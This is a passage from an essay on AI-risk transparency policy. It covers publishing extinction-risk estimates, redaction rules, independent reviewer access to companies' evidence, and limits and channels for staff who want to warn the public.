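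Disclosing the danger does have drawbacks. To explain why its estimate of the extinction risk has doubled, a company might have to reveal that its AI can now do most of its research, which could spur rivals on. Bostrom points out that merely showing something is possible can help others achieve it. A company that published an honest estimate of 10% might also face lawsuits and nervous investors, while a competitor that made no estimate would not. Requiring every large developer to publish an estimate would remove most of that disadvantage, though each would still be tempted to choose assumptions that lower its estimate.

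The evidence is harder to deal with, because some of it is dangerous to publish and the company decides what to leave out. In California, a developer that redacts a document must describe what it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the original for five years. This helps investigators more than readers. A better arrangement would let independent reviewers see everything and publish their conclusions without the company's permission. METR changed its view of Anthropic's monitoring after seeing examples that the public could not see, which suggests such access is worth having. Bostrom warned that restrictions on information have often served special interests, so the reviewers shouldn't depend on the company for income or future access.

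Staff need some limits as well. An employee who could publish anything that worried her might release a stolen model or instructions for a weapon. The signatories of the 2024 letter agreed that staff should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily. If a company has an anonymous process for raising concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body, they agreed that staff should use it first. If it doesn't, they wanted staff to remain free to warn the public. That seems fair, and it gives companies a good reason to set up the process.
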